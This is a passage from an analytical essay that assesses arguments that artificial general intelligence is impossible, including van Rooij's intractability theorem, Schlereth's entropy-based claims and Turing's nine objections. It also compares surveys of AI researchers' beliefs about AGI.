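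A repaired proof also could not show that learning one fixed distribution is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates human behaviour. If that program fits within K, a method that ignores the samples and simply prints the program would solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour at once. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but a problem is tractable as long as a fast method exists. A theorem of this kind therefore has to cover a family of distributions, such as every culture people could have had, and show that no single method learns them all.

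Children are evidence against that. A baby can grow up to speak whichever language it hears and follow the customs of whichever society it is born into. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument, a child's brain already runs a method that can learn any of these languages and customs in under twenty years. The child inherits much from evolution and also learns by acting and being corrected, so it has more to work with than recorded samples. But Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same inheritance built in. Finding that method might still be extremely hard, but that is an engineering problem the theorem does not address.

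### Worst cases and ordinary cases

NP-hardness describes the worst cases of a problem. Guerzhoy compares the theorem to a claim that a particular logic puzzle is hard because it belongs to a hard family. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, one has to make each letter true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "A or not B or C", is true. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a fast method always works if every condition mentions at most two letters. Even without that restriction, engineers who check chip designs routinely solve SAT problems with huge numbers of letters, because real designs are far from the worst case. Cryptographers need nearly every message to be hard to decode, so they do not rely on NP-hardness alone.

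*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) examines a closely parallel argument about mathematics, that discovering proofs is inherently difficult because it is computationally complex. The argument treats proof discovery as a problem with infinitely many instances. One of the paper's case studies is the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s that a computer program settled in 1996. AI systems proved the cycle double cover conjecture and other open results in 2026, although the general problem had not become any easier.

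Hardness results of this kind also describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, not the size at which a problem becomes impractical to solve. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that trivially simple situations might be manageable, but say that situations of real human complexity would take astronomical resources. The second claim requires an estimate of how quickly the difficulty grows for human behaviour, which an NP-hardness proof cannot provide.

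Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is very hard to believe. A reply of 100 characters, made of letters and spaces, has about 10^143 possible forms. If English carries about one bit per character, roughly 10^30 of them make sense, so random typing would produce a sensible reply about once in 10^113 attempts. A chatbot that gave a human-like answer once in a thousand times would far exceed chance, and GPT-4.5's results in the 2025 Turing test suggest that chatbots do much better than that. They could say that such success must fade as situations become more complex, but that is a prediction about human behaviour that they did not prove.

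The low standard of doing slightly better than chance is also harder to meet than it looks. It is easy to meet for human behaviour alone, but extremely hard to meet for every distribution. Around 1990 the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved, for a standard model of learning, that a method that does slightly better than chance on every distribution can be turned into one that is almost always right.

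### The theorem since 2024

Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij stressed on social media that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. He answers that this restriction is too weak. It still allows meaningless strings that no person would write, and the output of a function designed to be impossible to reverse, because a computer can easily generate both.

*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 paper for psychologists by van Rooij and Guest, says that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They cite the 2024 proof for this without repairing it or mentioning Guerzhoy's objection, but they do narrow the claim. A footnote in the preprint says that AI systems cannot predict human performance "in a domain-general sense", but may do so on well-defined tasks. The preprint also says that AI systems "cannot possibly"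 approximate human behaviour reliably, whereas the published version says they cannot "realistically" do so in a reliable, domain-general way.

This is more cautious, and it fits people's experience of models that do well on one task and badly on a similar one. But the proof applies to any kind of behaviour, including labelling photographs, so it gives no reason to expect machines to succeed at narrow tasks and fail at general ones.

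The strongest part of the 2024 paper is its criticism of people who call AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must have a workable way to conduct it, and no company has proved that it has one. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. But an engineer can reasonably expect to succeed without one, as the Wright brothers did.

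### Schlereth's infinite choices

A series of papers posted in 2025, mostly on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, makes a much broader claim. Max M. Schlereth wrote them, according to a summary by the blogger mita in *AGI is Impossible*. Schlereth defines AGI as something that can act flexibly and competently in a wide range of human-like situations, and says that the theory of computation rules it out, at least for anything that runs an algorithm, however much computing power is available.

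Schlereth calls the obstacle the Infinite Choice Barrier. Schlereth, by then using the name ICBTheory, gives three grounds for it in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* (ICBTheory, 2025), a post announcing the third paper. One comes from Gödel's and Turing's limits on formal systems, which Penrose had already used. The others come from entropy and algorithmic complexity.

Entropy, in the sense of the American mathematician Claude Shannon, measures uncertainty in bits:

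H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the probability of each outcome, and the sum covers all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, Schlereth agrees that more information normally reduces entropy. But in some problems the probabilities have "heavy tails", with a parameter α of 1 or less, and more information supposedly raises entropy without limit. Each new fact would open up further meanings, so the machine would never reach a decision.

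α usually describes how quickly extreme outcomes become rarer. The chance of a result above *x* falls roughly as 1/x^α. When α is 1 or less, the average result is infinite. Some distributions have infinite entropy, but α ≤ 1 is not enough to produce it. For example, if the possible results are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the probability of *k* is 1/(k(k + 1)), then 1 has a probability of one half, 2 of one sixth and 3 of one twelfth. This distribution has α = 1 and an infinite average, but its entropy is about 2.95 bits, slightly less than for eight equally likely options.

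Schlereth says the papers extend Shannon's theory to cases where the set of possible meanings is unstable, so the proof depends on that extension. One reader objected that Shannon's measure has nothing to do with whether anyone can invent new concepts, so equating the two is "a metaphor, not a theorem". Schlereth answered that an appendix contains proofs in the style of Coq, a program that checks proofs. Even a fully checked proof would show only that the conclusion follows from the definitions, not that the definitions describe a real conversation or that a machine has to resolve every possible meaning before it speaks.

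One of Schlereth's examples suggests it does not. In it, a machine is asked a delicate personal question, weighs honesty against kindness, keeps finding new considerations and never answers. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT just gives an answer. Schlereth also cites a 2025 study by Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models broke down as puzzles became more complex. But those were puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, in which players move discs between pegs. The legal moves are fixed and easy to list, so the models' failure cannot come from endlessly multiplying meanings.

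The argument from complexity has much the same flaw as the headline about the Ingenia Theorem. Schlereth says that most real-world problems are incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than the problem itself. Most strings of zeros and ones are incompressible, since fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, but strings that come from human life are not typical. English text, for example, compresses very well.

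Several readers asked why the same reasoning would not rule out human intelligence, since people face the same open-ended situations and unstable meanings with finite brains. Schlereth told one reader that their "subtly ironic" writing showed they were not purely algorithmic, and that there is obviously more to people than symbols and rules. Chatbots can also write ironically, so this is poor evidence. Schlereth's reply also abandons the mathematical argument, because nothing about entropy distinguishes a brain from a computer. Schlereth can exempt people only by assuming they are not algorithmic, and anyone who already accepts that assumption has little need of the proof.

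## What the arguments share, and what would make one new

Schlereth's readers asked why a proof against intelligent machines would not also rule out intelligent people. The same question is worth asking about all eight arguments, as is whether any of them is new. Goertzel called four kinds of argument boring in 2008, but an argument can be boring without being wrong or old.

| Argument | What brains supposedly have | Why machines supposedly lack it | Kind of impossibility | Weakest step |
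|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | Insight beyond any set of rules, from unknown physics | Computers only follow rules | In principle, for anything that computes | People know for certain that their reasoning is sound |
| Hales | Conscious experience, produced by electromagnetic fields | Calculating a field does not produce one | Method-relative: programs on digital computers | Discovering a law of nature requires experience |
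| Tintner, later Roli and colleagues | The ability to create something truly new | Programs only recombine what they already have | Method-relative, but covering all programs | Programs cannot generate useful new options |
| Loosemore | Vital mechanisms that look meaningless | Designers leave them out | Method-relative: the usual ways of designing an AGI | Without a formula, designers must try mechanisms one by one |
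| Landgrebe and Smith | Complex dynamics that nobody can model | Engineers cannot emulate what they cannot model | In principle, by their own account | Building an AGI requires modelling a brain |
| Mahoney | Knowledge spread across billions of people | Collecting it costs a vast amount | None, only a very high price | People must supply most of the knowledge afresh |
| Dettmers | Dense, efficient hardware | Chips are running out of ways to improve | Practical | AGI needs more computing than anyone will be able to afford |
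| Van Rooij and colleagues | Suitable behaviour in almost any situation | No fast method can learn it from examples | Practical, and only for machine learning | A theorem about every learnable pattern applies to human behaviour |

Hales, Loosemore and Mahoney all thought people could build an AGI. Of the eight, only Penrose and Landgrebe and Smith claim impossibility in principle, and Landgrebe and Smith weakened their claim in 2026.

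Several of the weak steps hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Penrose's argument requires mathematicians to be certain of their own soundness, and Roli and colleagues emphasize that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver. Landgrebe and Smith require a machine to cope with a future unlike its past, and the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues covers patterns that no human could learn either. Other weak steps treat the way brains do something as the only way to do it. Hales does this with experience, and Landgrebe and Smith do it with the whole nervous system.

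### Turing's nine objections

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing then answered nine objections.

| Objection | Turing's reply | Nearest of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Theological: thinking belongs to the soul, which God gave only to people | God could give a soul to a machine | None |
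| Heads in the sand: thinking machines would be too dreadful | This calls for consolation, not refutation | None |
| Mathematical: Gödel's theorem and similar results limit every machine | Nobody has proved that people are free of such limits | Penrose |
| Consciousness: a machine must write a sonnet because of what it feels | By that standard, nobody can know that anyone else thinks | Hales, in part |
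| Various disabilities: no machine will ever do X | People generalise from the few simple machines they have seen | Landgrebe and Smith on puns and playgrounds |
| Lovelace: machines cannot originate anything | Machines often surprised him, and human ideas may also grow from teaching | Tintner |
| Continuity: nerves vary smoothly, while computers work in steps | A computer can still give the right sort of answer | Landgrebe and Smith, in part |
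| Informality: no rules cover everything a person might do | People may obey laws of nature without following rules of conduct | Roli and colleagues, in part |
| Extrasensory perception: telepaths can guess cards and machines cannot | He thought this strong, and suggested a telepathy-proof room | None |

Penrose's and Tintner's arguments have clear precedents. Turing had already rejected the step from Gödel's theorem to human superiority that Penrose originally made, noting that someone who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines at once, and that a cleverer machine may exist. Penrose's later argument from "I am F" and his physics are new.

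Landgrebe and Smith's case is less clear. The argument from continuity relies on a small error in measuring a nerve impulse making a large difference to what happens next, which is close to their point about chaos. Turing replied with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer can't predict exactly what such a machine will print when asked for π, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator will find it very hard to tell the two apart. Jonathan Simon made much the same reply in 2024, saying that a computer can simulate a typical hurricane without predicting any particular one.

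Turing also answered the idea that people must be able to model whatever they build. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The program was entirely mechanical, but an observer who saw only its behaviour could not have modelled it.

The other four arguments have no real precedent on the list. Turing did discuss Loosemore's subject, but as a practical matter. He proposed building a program like a child's mind and teaching it, and expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He thought the search for a good child program would be like evolution, but faster, because an experimenter who traced the cause of a weakness could choose a change to correct it. Modern training similarly calculates which way to adjust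 each weight.

In 1950, Turing estimated the resources a thinking machine would need. He thought sixty programmers might finish the programming in fifty years if none of their work was wasted. He quoted estimates of the brain's storage from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, the highest of which Mahoney later used for each person. Unlike Dettmers, he did not expect hardware to be the main problem, since parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Nobody could have made van Rooij's argument then, because it depends on the theory of intractable problems, which computer scientists developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

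About half of the eight arguments repeat something on Turing's list, at least in part. Two of the four that bored Goertzel, the arguments from complex systems and from cost, don't repeat anything on it. He was tired of those two because he kept hearing them from the same people, not because Turing had already listed them.

### Stock objections and stock replies

By the 1990s, teachers had replies ready for the most common objections. Stevan Harnad (1995), a cognitive scientist at the University of Southampton, called them "grandmother objections", ones everyone raises at first. When a student asked him for a list, he came up with eleven, though he had told her there were only about six to eight.

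Four of the eleven resemble Lovelace's objection: computers only follow their programs, can't do anything new, can't be creative and can't choose. Harnad's stock answers were that programs can use chance, modify themselves and have effects their programmers did not foresee. To objectors who meant *really* creative, like Einstein, he replied that most people aren't either. More than a decade later, members of the AGI list gave Tintner similar answers.

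Another objection on the list was that people have real histories and computers have only a "pseudo-past". Harnad replied that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would have no real history either, and that only its present state would matter. Roli and colleagues later made a claim similar to the objection, that an AI program's outputs do not depend on its own history.

Harnad thought two of the objections had serious versions. One is that programs do only small parts of what people do, and there are many ways to do a small part. He agreed, but said the objection would weaken as programs approached the full range of human abilities. The other is that a computer's symbols have no connection of their own to the things they stand for, which is called the symbol grounding problem. Hales's worry about contact with the outside world is related, though his solution is different. Some of Harnad's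 other answers were thin. For example, he answered the claim that computers can't have feelings only by saying that no one is entitled to assume this.

The philosopher Eric Dietrich and four co-authors wrote a history of the philosophical objections, published in 2021. As Juvshik (2023) explains in a review of *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence*, they describe four "AI wars":

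- whether AI is possible at all, including Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem
- what design a mind needs
- whether anything inside a machine can have meaning
- the frame problem, which is how a machine could judge what is relevant

They answer that Lucas wrongly confines a machine to proving statements inside one formal system. A program can also reason about that system from outside, as a logician does.

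Sullins (2020), who co-wrote *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence* with Dietrich and others, wrote that the AI wars "are mostly quiet now". But Dietrich and his colleagues did not think every objection had failed. By Juvshik's account, they argue that knowledge requires consciousness, and that AI researchers have systematically ignored the philosophical version of the frame problem and so produced only specialized programs such as AlphaGo. Roli and colleagues continue the dispute over the frame problem by arguing that no algorithm can tell what is worth noticing. The book's second edition (2026) has a new part headed "Generative Models Reignite Old Controversies".

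### When repetition is fair

Repeating an argument does not make it wrong. Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem is still valid. An objector may also have to repeat a point because nobody has answered it, and three of the eight said this had happened to them.

Loosemore had the best case for saying he was misread, since some readers thought he was calling AGI impossible. Landgrebe and Smith's complaint that critics had answered arguments the two never made was also partly fair. Simon (2023), reviewing their book, called its main argument "original". Hales said that refuting him would take experiments, and nobody on the lists had run his robot test.

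Defenders of AGI repeat themselves too, by making optimistic forecasts. Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no better than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. GPT-4.5 beat that mark in 2025, about 25 years later than he predicted. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, recalls a 1958 press conference about the Perceptron, an early neural network, after which the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) attributes the field's several "winters", when interest and funding collapsed, to promises of this kind. Goertzel has made similar forecasts.

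Sceptics can fairly add that no missed deadline refutes the claim that AGI is possible, because its defenders can always say "not yet". The positive case rests on the argument from physics and on what machines have done. In 1950 machines had done very little, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

### Do sceptics move the goalposts?

Many defenders complain that sceptics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Turing described an early form of this. He wrote that people are unimpressed when someone explains how a machine could do a supposedly impossible thing, because they think the method, which must be mechanical, is "really rather base".

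Sometimes there is a good reason to change the standard. Rapaport mentions that Goethe called chess a touchstone of human intelligence. Programs now play far better than any person, yet a program that only plays chess can't follow a recipe or book a train. People had assumed that anything good at chess would be good at much else, as human players often are, but they learned that this isn't true of machines.

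Landgrebe and Smith raised their standard for conversation after chatbots had overcome obstacles the two had called insurmountable, which makes the change harder to defend. Tintner avoided this problem by never setting a standard.

Enthusiasts, by contrast, lower the standard. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, aimed at machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has declared that AGI is here, though by most definitions it is not.

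A fair standard is one that ordinary people can meet and that is stated before the result is known. Anyone who later replaces it should explain what it failed to measure. Harnad set a good example in 1995 by stating in advance what would make one of the objections unconvincing.

### Four kinds of new content

An argument that only rearranges old premises can't establish more than the old argument did. To deserve new consideration, an argument should contain at least one of the following.

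**A new premise** is a fact or supposed fact that earlier arguments did not use. It also has to be true for the argument to work. Telepathy was such a premise in 1950. Turing thought the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming, and imagined a telepath who correctly names the suits of 130 cards out of 400. Guessing would get about 100 right, and luck would produce a score as high as 130 less than once in a thousand attempts. Given what he believed, Turing was right to take the objection seriously, but later experimenters could not reliably reproduce the telepathy results.

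**A new theorem.** Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. Failed attempts to program it could not prove this, because a later attempt might succeed. But the theorem has to be about thinking, not just a formal problem with a similar name.

A new measurement could make an argument new, because claims that something is too slow, too large or too expensive depend on numbers. Tegmark's calculation improved the debate about quantum effects in the brain, even though his critics found mistakes in it, because they could then dispute particular quantities instead of whether the brain is too warm for them.

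A new argument should make a prediction that could fail, saying what machines will be unable to do and preferably by when. Around the time of the Perceptron, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published what Scaruffi calls a "proof" about machine translation. His best-known example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens, so the pen must be a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect a machine to have that sort of knowledge. Translation does require it, but he was wrong that machines couldn't learn it. People could test his claim because he had named a specific sentence that machines should be unable to translate.

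These tests check whether an argument is new, not whether it is right. Restating an old argument more clearly can also be valuable, but it should not persuade anyone who already understood the original.

An argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible proves too much if it would also show that brains can't be intelligent, or that evolution couldn't have produced them. Evolution produced brains without a theory of intelligence, a plan or mathematics.

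The check on evolution has limits. Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, so its success is little guide to the resources needed to build general intelligence. Evolution may also have been very lucky. Any beings able to ask how intelligence arose would find that it had evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens.

### The tests applied

| Argument | New content | Prediction that could fail | Would it rule out brains? | Would it rule out evolution producing them? |
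|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | Premise: gravity collapses quantum states in a non-computable way | Careful questioning will usually expose a computer | No, if brains use that physics | No |
| Hales | Premise: contact with the world depends on the physics of experience | A programmed robot will fail the knight's-move test | No, if experience works as he says | No |
| Tintner, later Roli and colleagues | Premise, from Roli and colleagues: nobody can list an object's uses | No algorithm will hold a real conversation (Tintner) | Yes, unless brains do something no algorithm can | Yes, if variation and selection create nothing new |
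| Loosemore | Premise: a mechanism's form may give no hint of its function | Nobody can engineer a system with his four features to behave as planned | No | No |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Premise: seven properties make brains impossible to model | Conversation machines will miss puns and cries for help | Partly, since people can't predict an open future either | Yes, if making a mind requires a model of one |
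| Mahoney | Measurement: the knowledge and computing needed | Automating all work will cost about $1 quadrillion | No | No |
| Dettmers | Measurement: shrinking gains from better chips | Scaling has one or two years left | No | No |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Theorem: AI-by-Learning is intractable | AI will fail to match people as situations grow more complex | Yes, because children learn | No, since evolution did not learn from records of behaviour |

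All eight arguments contain something new, so the charge of repetition is too broad. It comes closest to fitting Tintner's own emails, because the most original premise in that row of the table comes from Roli and colleagues.

The new material in these arguments often does not address the premise that needed support. Penrose's physics, for example, does not support the claim that mathematicians know their reasoning is sound, and Dettmers's figures for chips do not show what an AGI requires. Mahoney's argument is stronger in this respect because his numbers bear directly on his claim.

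Landgrebe and Smith could answer the check on evolution by saying that their premise covers only engineers. That would save the premise, but engineers can also set up a search and keep whatever works, as people do when they train neural networks.

Tintner's prediction about conversation has failed, and so has Loosemore's about his four features. Landgrebe and Smith's predictions have had mixed results. Hales's test has not yet had a fair trial, and it is too early to judge Dettmers's prediction fully.

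### What researchers believe

Researchers who doubt AGI often mean that it is far away. LessWrong's page on AGI scepticism quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who said AGI might happen someday but doubted that it would in "the next couple of centuries". Surveys seldom separate this view from the belief that AGI is impossible.

The closest thing to a direct count of AI researchers who think AGI is impossible is a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), dates the survey to the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible should have disagreed, so their share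 is probably below 24%. It may be far below, because some researchers may have disagreed only because they think people might choose not to build AGI. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, points out that only 4% of the researchers invited to the UCL survey took part, compared with 15% for its own.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that rival survey. In October 2023 they asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests the answers depend heavily on the wording.

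Neither date shows how many researchers would answer "never". Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This curve always rises toward 100% over time, so the results could not represent someone who thought AGI had no chance of ever arriving.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) left more room for doubt when it surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The remaining 20% includes the chances of slow progress, disasters and disagreement over the definition, as well as impossibility.

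Doubts about present methods are much more common. The Decoder describes a survey of 475 people for the AAAI report, in which 76% of those who answered the question thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the mathematical results of 2026. According to the report's chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies, there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building such systems to match people.

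*Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of 67 experts, includes a question about possibility in principle, but for computers with subjective experience rather than AGI. The median estimate was a 90% chance that such computers are possible, and the most common answer was 100%. The median estimate of the chance that anyone will ever create one was 73%. The sample probably included too many people who already took the idea seriously, so these figures are likely higher than a wider survey would find.

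Older polls sometimes offered "never" as an answer. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports one from AI@50, a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents chose "never". The audience included surviving participants from the 1956 workshop, theorists and graduate students. "Every aspect" may include feelings, so some who chose "never" might still have accepted that AGI is possible. Opinion seems to have changed a lot since then, but nobody has put the same question to a comparable group.

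The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But experts can also be too cautious. The review reports that in 2025 a quarter of one panel gave AI a chance of about 30% or less of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, the following year.
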